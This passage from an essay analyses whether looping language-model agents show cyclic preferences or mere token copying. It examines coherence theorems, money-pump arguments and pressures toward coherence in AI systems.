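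Even on the behavioural reading, where each search reveals a preference, the money-pump argument wouldn't apply to this agent, because five identical searches contain no preference cycle.

There is a more general problem with reading preferences off behaviour. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function, a function that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the next action. Then define

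$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent would in fact do } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Every agent gets the highest possible score on its own version of this function. Under greedy decoding, the model that writes "The shop opens at nine." forever scores 1 at every token. On this reading it is perfectly coherent and wastes nothing, because its goal is an endless shop notice. We can defend the hotel agent in the same way, by saying its goal is to tour the three hotels and pay for each move. Such a defence is sometimes correct. As Grace points out, an airline hasn't money-pumped a customer who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

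The preferences behind the hotel agent's log are cyclic if they are about hotels, but can be consistent if they are about whole histories. Behaviour in a single run can't show which they are about.

Gustafsson avoids the problem by treating two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could prefer one to the other. He argues that having been money-pumped wouldn't matter in itself to a rational agent. That may work as a standard of rationality, but it is less helpful for predicting what a language model will do, since training doesn't guarantee that a model's preferences will be rational.

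Grace's answer is more useful here. An outsider may be able to describe an agent's behaviour as coherent, but whether the agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce the behaviour. She illustrates this with two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily talking. In the other, one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea, and neither will give way. From the outside, both cars are standing still, but the couples will probably do different things later.

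The two readings differ much less if "behaviour" includes what an agent would do in other conditions. Someone who defines preferences only by choices can still distinguish a copying agent from one with cyclic preferences, because the two react differently to a new price or a reworded history. The behavioural reading goes wrong only when someone uses it to infer a preference from each step of a single log.

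### What the diagnosis changes

Suppose the hotel agent would pay up to 5 coins to move from A to B, 3 to move from B to C, and 2 to move from C to A. If each swap costs 1 coin, it keeps circling until it runs out of money. If each swap costs 2.5 coins, it moves to B and then to C but stops there, because it would pay only 2 coins to return to A. If each swap costs 6 coins, it never leaves A. The weakest of the three preferences sets the highest fee at which the loop continues, and that limit stays the same however many laps the agent has made.

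Copying is different. In the rough model used earlier, $n$ copies add $cn$ to the log-odds of a repeat, and the expected gain $g$ from repeating adds $vg$. If we measure $g$ in coins, a fee of $f$ lowers it by $f$. The fee that brings the chance of a repeat down to 50% is then

$$f=g+\frac{c\,n}{v}$$

With $c=0.5$, $v=1$ and $g=-2$, the required fee is 2 coins after eight copies, 6 after sixteen and 18 after forty, so a fee that would stop the agent early in the loop may have little effect later. In practice the required fee should level off, since the self-reinforcement effect does. Rewording the history should weaken the copying without any fee, whereas the agent with cyclic preferences would keep swapping.

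Repetition loops and preference cycles also call for different remedies. A repetition penalty makes it harder for an agent to write the same command again, but an agent that prefers the next hotel can still switch by wording its request differently. Training against loops, as in Antidoom, can stop a model from copying without changing how it ranks any two options. *DeLoop*, however, trains the agent to choose other actions, which could also affect its preferences. Asking the model to compare the options in fresh contexts before and after training would show whether its preferences had changed.

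Mistaking copying for cyclic preferences can also distort measurements of coherence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs loop, 95 because of copying and 5 because of cyclic preferences. Someone who counts every loop as a preference cycle will report incoherence in 10% of runs. If developers train away the copying, the figure falls to 0.5%, and the model seems twenty times more coherent. But the same 5 runs are still cyclic, and the model is no closer to maximising expected utility. Teaching a cyclic agent to look ahead could have a similar effect, since the agent might stop circling but still pay in the upfront pump.

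### Does any theorem rule out incoherent agents?

Some writers on AI risk have argued that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, meaning they will choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. They reason that any other agent would sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative by the agent's own standards. They often cite theorems that are supposed to prove this.

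The best-known coherence theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, states that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. They must be complete, so that given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must be transitive, so that an agent that prefers one option to a second and the second to a third also prefers the first to the third. They must also satisfy independence and continuity, which concern options with uncertain outcomes. The theorem does not show that violating these conditions exposes an agent to exploitation or loss. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but they rely on assumptions that one can reject.

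An agent whose preferences violate completeness can avoid a sure loss without maximising expected utility. Suppose it has no preference between a hotel by the sea and one in the mountains, and a £1 discount on either doesn't change that. It isn't indifferent, because an indifferent agent would prefer whichever hotel was discounted. If it starts with the sea hotel, it might swap it for the mountain hotel, then swap back to the sea hotel at £1 more than the original price. It can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This policy never requires it to act against a preference, as long as its preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it reasons backwards from the later ones.

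Gustafsson discusses a similar policy of following one's earlier plan unless one prefers not to. He finds it hard to see what would be irrational about abandoning the plan later if the agent doesn't prefer to keep it. This is a serious objection if the question is what rationality requires. But it isn't enough to support a prediction about AI systems, because an agent can follow the policy and avoid the loss whether or not rationality requires it.

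The hotel agent could follow a simpler rule, never to return to a hotel it has given up. This would end the repeated payments but leave its preferences cyclic. If it starts at A, it moves to B and then to C, and refuses to pay to return to A, even though it would rather pay the fee and have A than stay at C. Its final hotel also depends on where it started. It ends at C if it starts at A, at A if it starts at B, and at B if it starts at C.

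The gap between the theorems and actual behaviour is even wider for token-level loops. The invoice agent may meet all four conditions when it compares its options and still waste £20, because consistent preferences can't prevent losses if something else determines an agent's next action.

### Does the agent really return to the same state?

In *a confusion about preference orderings*, the blogger nostalgebraist asks why a circle of preferences should be bad. If the agent cares only about the hotel, a trip from A through B and C back to A leaves it where it started. The trip is a loss only if the agent also cares about money, and then it doesn't return to the same state, because it starts with A and 10 coins and ends with A and 7. To complete the circle, it would have to get three coins back for nothing.

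An agent that can plan would notice the money pump. Without planning, an agent will do badly even if its preferences contain no cycles. Suppose it starts at A, ranks C above A and A above B, and can reach C only by going through B. If it only ever moves to something it likes better, it will stay at A forever. So nostalgebraist blames the loss in a money pump on the agent's inability to plan.

This is a good objection to the simple pump, but the upfront pump shows that planning isn't always enough. The post also concedes that an agent with cyclic preferences has no best outcome to aim at, so it's unclear what the agent should plan for, and suggests that this may be the real reason to avoid such preferences. A comment below the post defends a limited version of the money-pump argument, which holds under the substantive assumptions that the agent would still pay a little for each swap and that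 its past trades don't change what it prefers.

Agents built on language models don't return to quite the same state either, because the transcript normally grows with every lap. The hotel may be the same, but the agent has fewer tokens left. This is a loss by the agent's own standards only if it wanted something those tokens could have achieved. A reasoning model that loops until the output limit can no longer answer the question, which is a real loss if answering was its goal. A model that repeats a shop notice may have no goal that the repetition frustrates, in which case the cost falls on whoever pays for the computing.

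### Does pressure against waste make agents coherent?

Grace agrees with Shah that coherence arguments don't logically rule out any behaviour, but thinks they can still make some behaviour more likely. AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, also concludes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour. Grace describes three ways waste could create pressure towards coherence. An agent may reform its own preferences, its makers may design or select more coherent agents, and coherent agents may outcompete less coherent ones. She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is and notes that it hasn't made humans fully coherent.

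Self-reform works differently for the two kinds of loop. An agent with cyclic preferences has to give up or change at least one of them, and it isn't obvious that it has a reason to, because it approved of every swap. Grace leaves open whether an incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards. The invoice agent's preferences don't conflict in this way and already favor stopping, so it has a reason to stop but may be unable to.

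Shah's essay starts from the idea that we shouldn't expect to spot failures of coherence in a superintelligent agent, since the agent could spot them too. But spotting a copying loop may not be enough to stop it. One Gemma 4 model wrote "I am looping" and then tried the same list again. An agent may need help from outside the context, such as a program that removes the repeated text.

Developers probably put more pressure on copying loops than on cyclic preferences. A copying loop can use up a whole token budget, and it's easy to find in a log. A cyclic preference may cost only an occasional fee, or nothing if the relevant choices never come up. Developers can also cap the number of steps, which limits the damage from either kind of loop without fixing its cause. Grace notes that coherence arguments may not apply to systems without preferences, but that their makers' preferences probably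 create a similar pressure. That seems the best description of token-level loops, which developers remove because they waste money, regardless of the model's preferences.

Defenders of coherence arguments have a stronger reply when they appeal to training. Reinforcement learning that rewards results will penalise an agent for going in circles, whatever the cause, and is unlikely to favour an elaborate desire to go in circles for its own sake. This is a good reason to expect fewer loops. But training can reduce loops in several ways, such as by making the agent copy less, stop early, or refuse to return to an option it has given up. Only some of the possible changes would give the agent a single consistent ranking, and all the changes earn the same reward if the results are equally good.

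Removing copying can still make an agent more goal-directed. Grace argues that less wasteful agents pursue their goals more forcefully, and this applies even if their preferences haven't changed. But if those preferences are cyclic, the agent may become easier to exploit. An agent that has copied "keep A" ten times in a row will probably refuse the next swap too. Once it stops copying, it may start paying for every swap.
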